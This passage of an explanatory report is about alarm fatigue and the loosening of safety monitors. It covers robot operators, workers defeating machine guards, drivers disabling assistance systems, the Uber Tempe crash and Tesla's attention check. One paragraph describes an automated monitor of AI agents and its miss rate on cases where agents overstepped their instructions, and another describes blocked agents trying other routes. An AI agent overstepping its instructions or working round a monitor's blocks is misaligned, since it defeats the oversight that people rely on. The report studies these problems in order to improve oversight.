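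Robot operators may also get less feedback than Dixon's students, who saw a green or red screen after every trial. An operator who wrongly lets a robot proceed may never hear about the glass it broke. The CSIRO experiment with a real robot found lower workload when fewer alerts were useless, but its ten-minute sessions were too short for the habits that Yu's reviewers develop over months. The laboratory and hospital results are good grounds for expecting operators to get slower and less careful, but they can't be used to estimate by how much.

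### Do better alarms help?

One remedy is to have each alarm show how likely a real problem is. Suppose the example monitor marks 80 of its 545 alarms as red, 32 of them justified, and the other 465 as yellow, 16 of them justified. An operator who matches the response rate for each colour to its share of justified alarms answers 40% of the red alarms and 3% of the yellow ones. The operator still answers about 48 alarms, but reaches 13 bad runs instead of 4.

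The benefit of grading alarms is less certain in practice. Colcombe's dissertation on conflict detection compared two-stage with three-stage alerts while people also did a tracking task and a memory task. Lower thresholds led to more false alarms and worse performance on those other tasks. The more informative alerts still interrupted people and did not make up for this. But the Swedish emergency staff confirmed high-severity alarms 12 times as fast as low-severity ones, so people do use grades when they believe them. Grading seems more useful for deciding which call to answer first than for justifying more calls.

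Removing alarms that require no action is the more direct approach, but identifying them takes care. In *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, the most frequent alarms were low-priority warnings about oxygen levels that stopped by themselves. The log didn't show whether the baby had recovered unaided or a nurse had turned up the oxygen, so the team had to find out before deciding whether to remove these alarms. A robot's log has the same gap if it records that an operator opened a request but not whether they changed anything.

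Removing too many alarms can also deprive operators of information they use. Stanton, Harrison and colleagues concluded in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* that alarm reduction in process control had been less successful than people expected, apparently for this reason. A robot could keep such information in a list that operators can consult, without a sound or a pop-up. Training has had modest results. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they received a manual and 46.9% afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so other changes on the unit could account for the gain.

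A third approach, used with software agents, is to have a second program check each alarm before it reaches a person. Anthropic uses a quick filter that blocks when in doubt, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 harmless actions by agents working for the company's own staff. Adding the second check reduced this to 0.4%, or from 850 needless blocks to 40. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic concedes that someone who carefully reviews every action might be worse off with the automated check.

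A blocked agent usually tries another route, and the system calls a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. A robot with an empty gripper could likewise look again or retry the grasp before asking for help. It can't safely retry with a pan of hot oil, because the second attempt may cause an accident.

Whichever remedy a company picks, it can use the method of Anthropic's experiment to check whether operators still read the requests. It could occasionally plant a request whose proposed action is plainly wrong, and make sure the robot won't carry out the action even if the operator approves it. Adding ten of these to 500 real requests would increase the workload by 2%. An operator as inattentive as the average tester in that experiment would approve eight or nine of them.

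## How users override or disable protective functions

Someone who works beside a robot can often switch its monitor off. This goes further than approving a request without reading it, which leaves the monitor running and able to catch the next problem. Most of the evidence on why people disable protective functions comes from older ones, such as guards on factory machines and lane warnings in cars.

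### Four ways to get a stopped robot moving

Suppose an arm at a packing bench stops because its monitor has raised an alarm. The worker at the bench has four ways to get it going again:

| Action | What the worker does | What protection remains |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissing one alarm | Looks, finds nothing wrong and lets the arm continue | All of it, for the next problem |
| Restarting without checking | Presses "resume" without looking | All of it, but the cause of the stop may still be there |
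| Lowering a setting | Makes the monitor less sensitive, which raises its threshold | Only against the clearest problems, until someone changes the setting back |
| Disabling the function | Switches the monitor off or covers its camera | None from this monitor, until someone restores it |

Users are meant to dismiss false alarms. But if they lower a setting or disable the monitor, the change carries over to the next shift, whose workers may rely on protection that has been reduced or turned off.

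If people switch the monitor off some of the time,

share of troubled runs caught = share the monitor detects × share of runs with the monitor on

A monitor that detects 95% of troubled runs when it is on, but is off for 30% of all runs, catches about 67% of them overall, fewer than a more lenient monitor that detects 80% and always stays on. This assumes trouble is equally common with the monitor on and off. The real gap is probably larger, because people tend to disable protection for awkward jobs.

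### Who saves time and who pays

Suppose the monitor stops the packing arm needlessly five times per shift, and the worker loses two minutes each time, or 200 minutes over 20 shifts. Without the monitor, the arm would have one extra accident in those 20 shifts. Cleanup and repairs would take 300 minutes, so the company is better off with the monitor on. But if a maintenance team does most of the repairs and the worker loses only 30 minutes, switching the monitor off saves the worker 170 minutes. To remove this incentive by reducing false alarms alone, engineers would have to cut them from 100 to fewer than 15 over the 20 shifts.

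Experience also leads the worker to underestimate the hazard, since nothing goes wrong on 19 of the 20 shifts. In *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006) found that machine workers in Germany rated the hazard on machines with disabled protection significantly lower than inspectors did. In many cases the workers also faced no penalty, and they benefited every day from working faster.

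### How often people defeat safeguards

The largest recent survey comes from DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers. Between 2020 and 2022 it asked 839 people, nearly 70% of them workplace safety professionals, about defeating safeguards, which means bypassing them or making them ineffective. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, respondents estimated that people defeat safeguards on 27.2% of machines, temporarily for a particular task on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. A permanently defeated safeguard is especially dangerous for people who don't know it has been defeated.

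Respondents most often said that people defeat safeguards to troubleshoot and clear faults (63.3%), followed by setting up (52.1%) and repairs (51.1%). In all of these tasks, someone needs to see or reach into a machine while it moves. People frequently or permanently defeat movable guards, such as doors that stop the machine when opened, according to 45.4% of respondents. Only 14.9% said the same of light barriers, two-hand controls and similar devices, which get in the way less. A robot's monitor is more like a light barrier because it doesn't block anyone's view or reach, but it loses that advantage if it keeps stopping the robot unnecessarily.

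Half of the respondents (50.7%) knew of a case of defeating that a superior was aware of, and only 16.9% could rule it out. DGUV treats this awareness as tolerance, although a superior might also find out and put a stop to it. It then compared the two groups of companies:

| | Defeating tolerated | Not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with defeated safeguards | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with permanently defeated safeguards | 10.9% | 5.7% |
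| Companies where defeating had led to an accident | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence on whether safeguards are defeated. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't prove it. If a machine can't be repaired with its guard closed, workers would be more likely to defeat the guard and managers more likely to let them. Company size could also explain part of the gap, because small companies had more defeating (37.1% of machines, against 23.1% in large ones) and more superiors who knew about it. About one respondent in five had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat a safeguard while installing or servicing a machine.

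The earlier survey by Lüken and colleagues drew on 940 questionnaires and put the share at 37%, of which 14% was permanent and 23% temporary. The drop from 37% to 27.2% looks like progress, but the older figure counts protective devices and the newer one counts machines, which can have several devices each. The older survey also covered metalworking. In the newer one, the estimate for wood and metal companies was 39.6% of machines, so the two surveys don't show a decline. (Most respondents in the newer survey did believe that defeating had become less common over the previous ten years.)

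These figures are all experts' estimates, and answers in the newer survey varied widely. DGUV recruited respondents through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, so people who worry about the defeating of safeguards may have been more likely to take part. The questions covered guards and similar safeguards, which people defeat mostly because the devices obstruct their work. False alarms are only one kind of obstruction, so 27% is not a reliable forecast for robots with learned monitors.

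### Assessing the incentive in advance

DGUV's research institute also developed a method for finding out where people will be tempted. It became part of ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, the devices that stop a machine when someone opens a guard. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024) is the current edition. DGUV's *A new app* (2018) and DGUV's *MaSeM*, which describe software for the method, set out the steps:

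1. List the machine's operating modes and protective devices.
2. For each device, list every task that people do in the area it protects.
3. For each task, check whether the operating mode permits it and whether a person can do it without defeating the device. If either answer is no, the machine is unsafe, whatever the remaining answers are.
4. Rate what people would gain by defeating the device, such as faster output or a better view. Even a minor gain counts as an incentive.

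Applied to the packing arm, the assessment might look like this:

| Task | Possible with the monitor on? | Gain from disabling it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing cardboard boxes, one needless stop a week | Yes | 2 minutes a week | Slight incentive |
| Packing shiny tins, ten needless stops a shift | Yes | 20 minutes a shift | Strong incentive |
| Teaching the arm a new grip, when any hand in view stops it | No | The task becomes possible | Unsafe |

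The problem with the tins requires a better score or a new calibration. Recalibrating won't help with the teaching task, which needs its own operating mode. A designer can spot the teaching problem before the robot is deployed, but the number of needless stops depends on the site, so someone has to repeat the assessment once the robot is working there.

*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) tested a longer assessment for machines already in use. It lists 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards, including habit, time pressure and managers who tolerate bypassing. Five safety practitioners applied it to 37 activities on 18 machines in four Quebec plants. People bypassed safeguards in 20 of the activities, but this isn't a typical rate because the practitioners had picked activities where they knew or suspected bypassing might happen.

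Convenience was an incentive in 18 of the 20 cases. In 17, the worker had to remove the safeguard to do the job at all. The list also included unreliable safeguards that disturb the work with false alarms, trips and restarts, but the practitioners didn't mark this item for any of the 37 activities. This is evidence that false alarms are not the reason workers defeat most safeguards in factories. It applies less to robot monitors, because most of the safeguards in these plants were guards and interlocks, which have fewer ways to raise a false alarm than software that analyzes camera images.

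In one activity, teaching a robot inside its enclosure, people bypassed the emergency stop that was triggered by opening the enclosure. The tool gave this case its highest rating, but that rating requires that people already bypass the safeguard, so it can't count as a successful prediction. The study reports 82% satisfaction with the tool (18 "yes" answers out of 22), but it didn't measure whether bypassing became less common afterwards.

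### What drivers switch off

For cars, researchers can check the settings instead of asking for estimates. Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) did this for *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, checking cars brought in for service at dealerships around Washington, DC, in 2023. They included only functions that stay off once a driver switches them off.

| Function | Cars that had it | Switched on |
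|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 293 | 93% |
| Lane warning or lane keeping | 2,384 | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | 1,214 | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 763 | 14% |

The last figure exaggerates how many drivers rejected the sound. Many of the cars were Mazdas, and at least one Mazda model left the factory with its speed warnings off, so a lot of drivers may never have tried the sound.

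Lane systems used to be much less popular. *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reported that they were switched on in only 51% of 983 vehicles. The alerts can sound quite often in ordinary driving when there is no danger, for instance when a driver changes lanes without signalling. Such an alert is correct by the system's rule but useless to the driver, much like a novelty alarm about a robot that is working normally.

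By the second study, almost all the newer cars could steer back into the lane as well as warn the driver, and most makers had replaced beeps with a vibrating steering wheel. Many had also moved the off switch from a button to a settings menu, and systems controlled through a menu were 15% more likely to be on. The second sample also included many more Mazdas and Volvos, whose drivers rarely switch the system off. But use was also higher in Fords, Hondas and Volvos than in earlier cars of the same make, so the improvement seems real.

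MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025) surveyed about 13,400 drivers, mostly in Germany and Austria. It found that 30.7% switch off lane keeping, compared with 12.8% for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The most common reason for switching off lane keeping was unpleasant interventions (54.4%), ahead of poor reliability (32.8%) and unpleasant warnings (27.9%). Active steering therefore does not seem to stop drivers from disabling lane keeping if it steers at the wrong moment.

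Among more than 500 German truck drivers, 56% said they switch off lane keeping, but only 5% said they switch off the emergency brake assistant, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying. The drivers mostly leave on a function that seldom interferes and switch off one that often does. Their answers aren't directly comparable with the American observations, because a driver who switches off lane keeping for one narrow road counts in the survey but may have it on again at the dealership.

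### Tape over the sensors

The cliff sensors on robot vacuum cleaners can give false alarms on black carpet. They shine infrared light at the floor, and the robot backs away when little of it returns, as at the top of a staircase. Black carpet also reflects little light, so some robots will not clean it. The manufacturer Wyze explained in a forum post that it offered no setting to disable the sensors, because they are essential in many homes and changing the navigation software would take a lot of work. It suggested covering all four sensors with light-coloured paper, but not in homes with stairs.

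Similar complaints have continued for other brands. In *Tapo RV30 Max Plus and Black & Red Carpet*, someone whose robot's firmware seems to date from October 2025 asked for a checkbox that disables the sensor on carpet. A user in *E4 problems with area rugs* offered to accept the blame for any fall in return for an official switch, and planned to use paper and tape in the meantime. Posts like these don't show how common the practice is, since people with working robots rarely write to forums.

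The tape is a worse override than almost anything an engineer would design, because it disables the sensors in every room when the problem is one rug, and it stays on when the robot moves to another floor. The software also has no record of the override. In *"Virtual Wall" as cliff sensor switch?*, one user describes a video in which a taped robot tumbles down stairs it had avoided before. Another user had the better idea of letting people mark a zone on the robot's map where it ignores the sensors.

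### Should there be an off switch?

The case for leaving out an override is strongest when the function rarely interferes and protects people other than the user. Emergency braking fits this description fairly well, and the carmakers that Cox and colleagues studied have mostly made it impossible to disable or made it switch back on at every start. One exception is the Ford F-150 pickup, whose drivers can turn it off because a snowplow or other equipment might be mounted on the front bumper. Users can easily leave a function off after their reason for disabling it has passed. Emergency braking was off in 14% of the F-150s in the study, although the researchers collected their data between August and October, when probably few of those trucks had a plow on.

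People will look for a way around a monitor that often stops the robot for nothing or makes a necessary task impossible. If it has no official override, they may improvise one with tape, and their workaround will probably be broader and harder to notice than a switch. For such monitors, a restricted override seems clearly better than none, at least until engineers have fixed the cause.

An override can be restricted to what the job requires. For teaching the packing arm, the Quebec study suggests measures such as a special operating mode, a reduced speed (a quarter of full speed, for example) and an enabling device, which is a switch the worker has to hold for the arm to move. The study also suggests keeping keys where only supervisors can reach them. In 11 of the 20 bypassing cases, the tools or keys for defeating the safeguard were within reach.

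An override should also end by itself. If a worker switches off the monitor to clear a ten-minute jam and forgets to switch it back on for a 40-hour week, the arm runs unmonitored for 240 times as long as necessary. Which?, a British consumer organisation, notes that European rules already require cars to switch functions such as emergency lane keeping back on at every start. But a driver who dislikes the function can make a habit of switching it off at the start of every trip. In the American study, 254 Mazdas had a button that disabled the lane system for one trip only. All of them had the system on in the settings menu, but the researchers couldn't tell how often drivers pressed the button on the road.

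A log of overrides would help detect such habits. If workers override the packing arm's monitor 20 times a week and 18 of those are for shiny tins, the engineers know which images to add to the calibration set. This works only if workers can report a nuisance without getting into trouble, since otherwise they have a reason to go back to tape. But a monitor that stops the arm when someone reaches into its path should have no off switch for ordinary packing, even if it sometimes stops the arm needlessly, because the person reaching in may not know that the monitor is off.

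## How companies come to loosen monitor thresholds

A company that raises a monitor's threshold changes its whole fleet, often with a routine software update, whereas a worker who tapes over a sensor changes only one robot. The company's incentives resemble those of the worker at the packing bench. False alarms take up staff time, reduce output and annoy customers every day, while misses are rare and part of the harm falls on other people.

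### A threshold that suits the company

Suppose a company runs delivery robots that make 10,000 trips a month. Each needless stop costs the company $3 in operator time and late deliveries. Each missed failure does $1,500 of damage, but the company pays only $300 of that, and passers-by bear the rest. The company can choose between three thresholds:

| Threshold | Needless stops | Missed failures | Cost to the company | Total cost |
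|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 1 | $1,800 | $3,000 |
| Medium | 200 | 2 | $1,200 | $3,600 |
| High | 50 | 5 | $1,650 | $7,650 |

The medium threshold costs the company the least, but the low one does the least total harm. If the company counts only its own costs, the expected-cost rule says it should stop a robot when the probability of trouble exceeds 3/303, or about 1%. If it counts everyone's costs, it should stop the robot when the probability exceeds 3/1,503, or about 0.2%.

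This can happen without anyone at the company being callous, because the other $1,200 never appears in its accounts. The benefit of a higher threshold also shows up much sooner than the harm. Moving from low to medium saves 300 stops in the first month. Average failures rise from one a month to two, but if they occur at random, 41% of months will still have no more than one. A manager who checks after a month could easily conclude that the change did no harm.

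### One second in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving software and a human operator at the wheel. The software included a deliberate delay called action suppression, which NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes. It worked as follows:

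1. The software detects an emergency, meaning a collision that it could prevent only by braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or by changing its deceleration faster than 5 m/s³.
2. For one second it holds back the planned braking. Meanwhile it checks whether the hazard is real and looks for another path, or the operator takes over.
3. If the hazard remains and braking within the two limits would prevent the collision, the car brakes up to those limits.
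4. If that would not be enough, the car sounds an alert and slows down gradually. It does not brake hard just to soften the impact.

Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Its cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind. The investigators don't say how many of those followed needless braking, but braking hard without need makes such crashes more likely.

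The table shows the final seconds, as recorded by the car.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other", and each switch discards her earlier positions |
| 2.6 | 45 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
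| 1.5 | 44 | It detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 | It detects a bicycle fully in the car's path, and action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40 | Suppression ends, the alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the car alerted her while it was suppressing the brakes. But NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that she got no alert when the suppression began.

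The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when suppression began. If it had started braking at once, within its own limits, the recorded speeds suggest it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The difference is small because the car's braking could increase by no more than 5 m/s³, so it needed more than a second to reach the maximum permitted. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on this rate of increase to 20 m/s³. With the higher limit and no delay, the impact speed would have been roughly 20 to 25 mph.

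### The official cause

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, rather than the delay, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that her personal phone, which had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, distracted her from watching the road and the driving system. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The agency also found that Uber contributed to the crash because it had inadequate procedures for assessing risk, supervised its operators poorly and did too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing factors that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona did not oversee testing sufficiently.

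The investigators accepted that briefly suppressing a planned action "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in an experimental system that is bound to raise false alarms. They objected to combining this delay with a car that would not brake hard to soften a crash. Visual Expert argues that the driving system itself, including its delay, should have been counted among the contributing factors. That criticism seems fair, although recognising Herzberg earlier would have mattered far more than shortening the delay.

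The delay's safety depended on the operator acting during it, and Uber had weakened that protection too. In autumn 2017 it cut the operators in each car from two to one, which it described as an operational decision that let it increase the number of test cars. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking in autonomous mode, partly because Volvo's and Uber's radars could interfere with each other. The business reason for using fewer operators is documented, but the only reason Uber gave for the delay was concern about false alarms, so any further commercial motive for it is inferred.

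### The cost of waiting for an alarm to persist

Many monitors require an alarm to last for some time before the robot acts on it. This works well against brief errors. Suppose that waiting half a second removes 80 of 100 false alarms, and waiting another half second removes only 15 more. The robot still travels the same distance during each half second of waiting, almost 10 metres at 43 mph.

With speed v, waiting time d and deceleration a, the distance a vehicle needs to stop is

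stopping distance = v × d + v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 25 mph and braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres, or about 20 if it starts braking one second later. The same delay carries a warehouse robot moving at 1 metre per second only one extra metre, which is harmless in an empty aisle but not when someone is standing half a metre away.

A fixed wait also uses up a larger share of the available time when the robot recognises a hazard late. In Tempe it took 1.0 of the last 1.2 seconds before the collision. If the software had recognised the collision five seconds ahead, the same wait would have left four seconds. Engineers who judge a wait by its average effect may therefore overlook the worst cases.

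A robot can often respond mildly at once and save the drastic response for an alarm that persists. A car could alert its operator immediately and brake lightly while it checks whether the hazard is real. Braking at 3 m/s² takes almost 7 mph off its speed in one second, and if the alarm was false, the people inside have felt only a gentle slowdown. The kitchen arm could slow down at the first sign of trouble and stop only if the sign lasts.

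Uber later shortened the action suppression delay in stages, testing the effect before removing the delay altogether. It reported no increase in false alarms. However, it was then testing at no more than 25 mph and had changed much of the other software, so the result doesn't show that the delay had been unnecessary at 45 mph.

### Tesla's attention check

A recent example involves the monitor that watches drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers and brakes by itself but must be supervised by a person. According to Electrek, a cabin camera tracks the driver's eyes, and the car warns a driver who looks at a phone for too long. If the driver doesn't respond, the car can switch FSD off and record a "strike", and five strikes suspend access to FSD.

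TeslaMagz's *Musk pushes texting on FSD as software grows* reports that in November 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told shareholders that the company would look at its safety statistics within a month or two and "will allow you to text and drive". In December, when someone asked whether the latest software version already allowed it, Musk replied, without citing statistics, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Electrek inferred that Tesla had relaxed its check on drivers in some situations, probably in stop-and-go traffic or at red lights. Tesla did not respond to a request for comment from Fortune (2025), which noted that the Model Y manual tells drivers not to use handheld devices with Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance system.

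A company can reasonably argue for some relaxation, because a warning to a driver who glances at a phone in a stationary car is close to a false alarm, and drivers who get many such warnings may stop heeding them. But nearly every US state bans texting while driving, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Full Self-Driving, Now With More Texting And Driving*. Sylhet Mirror's *Is texting behind the wheel of a self-driving Tesla crazy?* quotes Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, as saying that Tesla was going to "allow their drivers to break the law". CleanTechnica's *Tesla Allows Texting While Using FSD In Certain Situations* (2025) pointed out that Tesla accepts no liability for drivers who use their phones. Tesla would gain from a less annoying product while its drivers took on the legal risk.

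Tesla also has a financial incentive to relax the check. Musk's pay depends partly on business growth goals, including 10 million active FSD subscriptions, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Driving System FSD Moving to Subscription-Only Model* (2026). Fewer warnings would plausibly make FSD easier to sell. No public document shows that Tesla relaxed the check for this reason, so the motive is an inference.

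In September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic member of Congress, wrote to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, asking it to act on misuse of Tesla's systems. His letter cited an NBC News count of 43 videos of drivers asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, according to 凤凰网's *大量特斯拉车主开着FSD在路上睡觉 美众议员致信交通部要求制止* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. The videos show that the check can fail badly, but 26 of them are from before 2026, so they don't show whether the December change made it worse.

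### Carmakers and the emergency braking rule

Companies can also argue against a rule that would make them use a more sensitive monitor. In April 2024, NHTSA required new cars to brake automatically and avoid any contact with a vehicle or pedestrian in a series of tests, at speeds of up to 62 mph. Carmakers had until September 2029 to comply. The agency estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

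The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents the carmakers, asked the agency to reconsider. It argued that cars would have to brake so early that they would sometimes brake for nothing, and that drivers behind would run into them. When it simulated a test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstacle, the car had to respond within 0.35 seconds, which is too short for a wait like Uber's.

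NHTSA (2024) called these arguments "largely speculative". It acknowledged that there was too little data to say how often cars brake needlessly, and assumed the rule would not change the rate. It estimated the benefits at 17 to 21 times the costs, so it thought additional rear-end crashes were unlikely to change the result. The rule also includes two tests for false activations.

Toyota and Volkswagen proposed allowing contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that this would cause one more pedestrian death and more than 2,200 more injuries a year, at a cost of $179 million. If a rear-end crash caused by needless braking costs $20,000 on average (an assumed figure), about 9,000 extra crashes a year would cancel out the benefit of prohibiting contact. That is only 0.5% of the 1.75 million rear-end crashes in the US each year. The carmakers never showed that such an increase was likely, or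 that allowing slight contact would prevent it, but NHTSA had no data to rule it out.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in January 2025. Its *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) stressed that the alliance did not oppose automatic braking, only a requirement it considered infeasible. It also complained that the rule would make cars more expensive. Cost is therefore a documented motive, but nothing on record confirms the suspicion that false alarms are merely a more presentable argument. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* replied that NHTSA had already shown the standard to be feasible and had given carmakers five years to meet it.

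In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for its automatic emergency braking rule to 2031. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the technology has progressed less than expected, and preliminary tests of 2025 models found difficulties at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on needless braking. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the extension "an unnecessary delay" because 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic braking.

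### When loosening is justified

Engineers often set the first threshold too strictly, which is reasonable because they don't yet know how the robot will behave in service. Waymo, for example, dropped its confirmation check for known blackout areas after its cars had crossed thousands of dark traffic signals. The company has an obvious commercial interest in reducing delays, but the public also benefits from clear streets.

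A needless stop can also injure people. Carmakers have recalled vehicles because their automatic brakes could activate unexpectedly and cause a rear-end crash. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* is about two cars that reportedly came to a complete stop on freeways before the impacts. It is unclear whether false alarms caused those stops, but stopping on a freeway is not a safe default.

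In the delivery example, suppose each needless stop also costs other people $12 because the robot blocks the pavement. The total cost is then $9,000 at the low threshold, $6,000 at the medium one and $8,250 at the high one. The medium threshold, which the company prefers, now has the lowest total cost. If each needless stop cost other people $60, the high threshold would have the lowest total cost, and the company's monitor would be too strict.

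A company should therefore base any change on evidence about both kinds of error. Before raising its threshold from low to medium, the delivery company could replay three months of logs and look at the alarms that would disappear. There would be about 903, of which three were justified. A random sample of 50 would have an 84% chance of missing all three, so the company should review all the alarms that would disappear, or at least those with the most serious possible consequences. It should then test the new threshold on known failures and in staged hazards before releasing it.

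After releasing a looser threshold, the company needs a log of misses, including near misses that hurt nobody. It should compare the results with those under the original threshold as well as the previous one. If each of ten successive updates raises misses by 10%, no single increase looks alarming, but misses end up about 2.6 times as frequent. Deciding in advance what result would lead the company to reverse the change makes bad results harder to explain away.

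The person who approves a looser threshold should not be responsible for keeping the robots moving. At the time of the Tempe crash, Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations handled those duties. Uber later set up a separate safety department and made its operational safety team independent of development and testing. This separation doesn't guarantee good decisions, but it gives someone the job of objecting. It also helps counter the kind of tolerance that the surveys of factory safeguards found among superiors.

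### Liability, regulators and reporting

Liability can make the company bear the costs that its missed failures impose on others. If the delivery company had to pay the full $1,500 for each missed failure, its own costs would be $3,000, $3,600 and $7,650 at the three thresholds, and it would choose the low one. But victims may not sue, and the company may be able to shift the blame to an operator or driver.

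Regulators can make a miss much more expensive for a company than the damage it causes. Eight days after the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state, and Uber closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. A threat to sales can change a company's behaviour even without a crash. Tesla changed its marketing of driver assistance after California threatened to suspend its sales licence for 30 days, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Avoids California Sales Halt Over Autopilot Marketing* (2026), though that case concerned advertising, not the attention check.

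Recalls can force a company to tighten a monitor. In 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's attention check, but later videos of sleeping drivers suggest this did not solve the problem. NHTSA can also treat needless braking as a safety defect, so the threat of a recall discourages monitors that are too sensitive as well as those that miss too much.

The effect of incident reporting depends on what companies have to report. California's new reports on immobilised vehicles count robotaxis that get stuck, so a company can improve its figures by making its cars stop less readily. Crash reports give it the opposite incentive, but crashes are rare and may come long after the change that made them more likely. A regulator that required both counts, along with the date of every threshold change, could check whether changes that reduced stops also led to more crashes.
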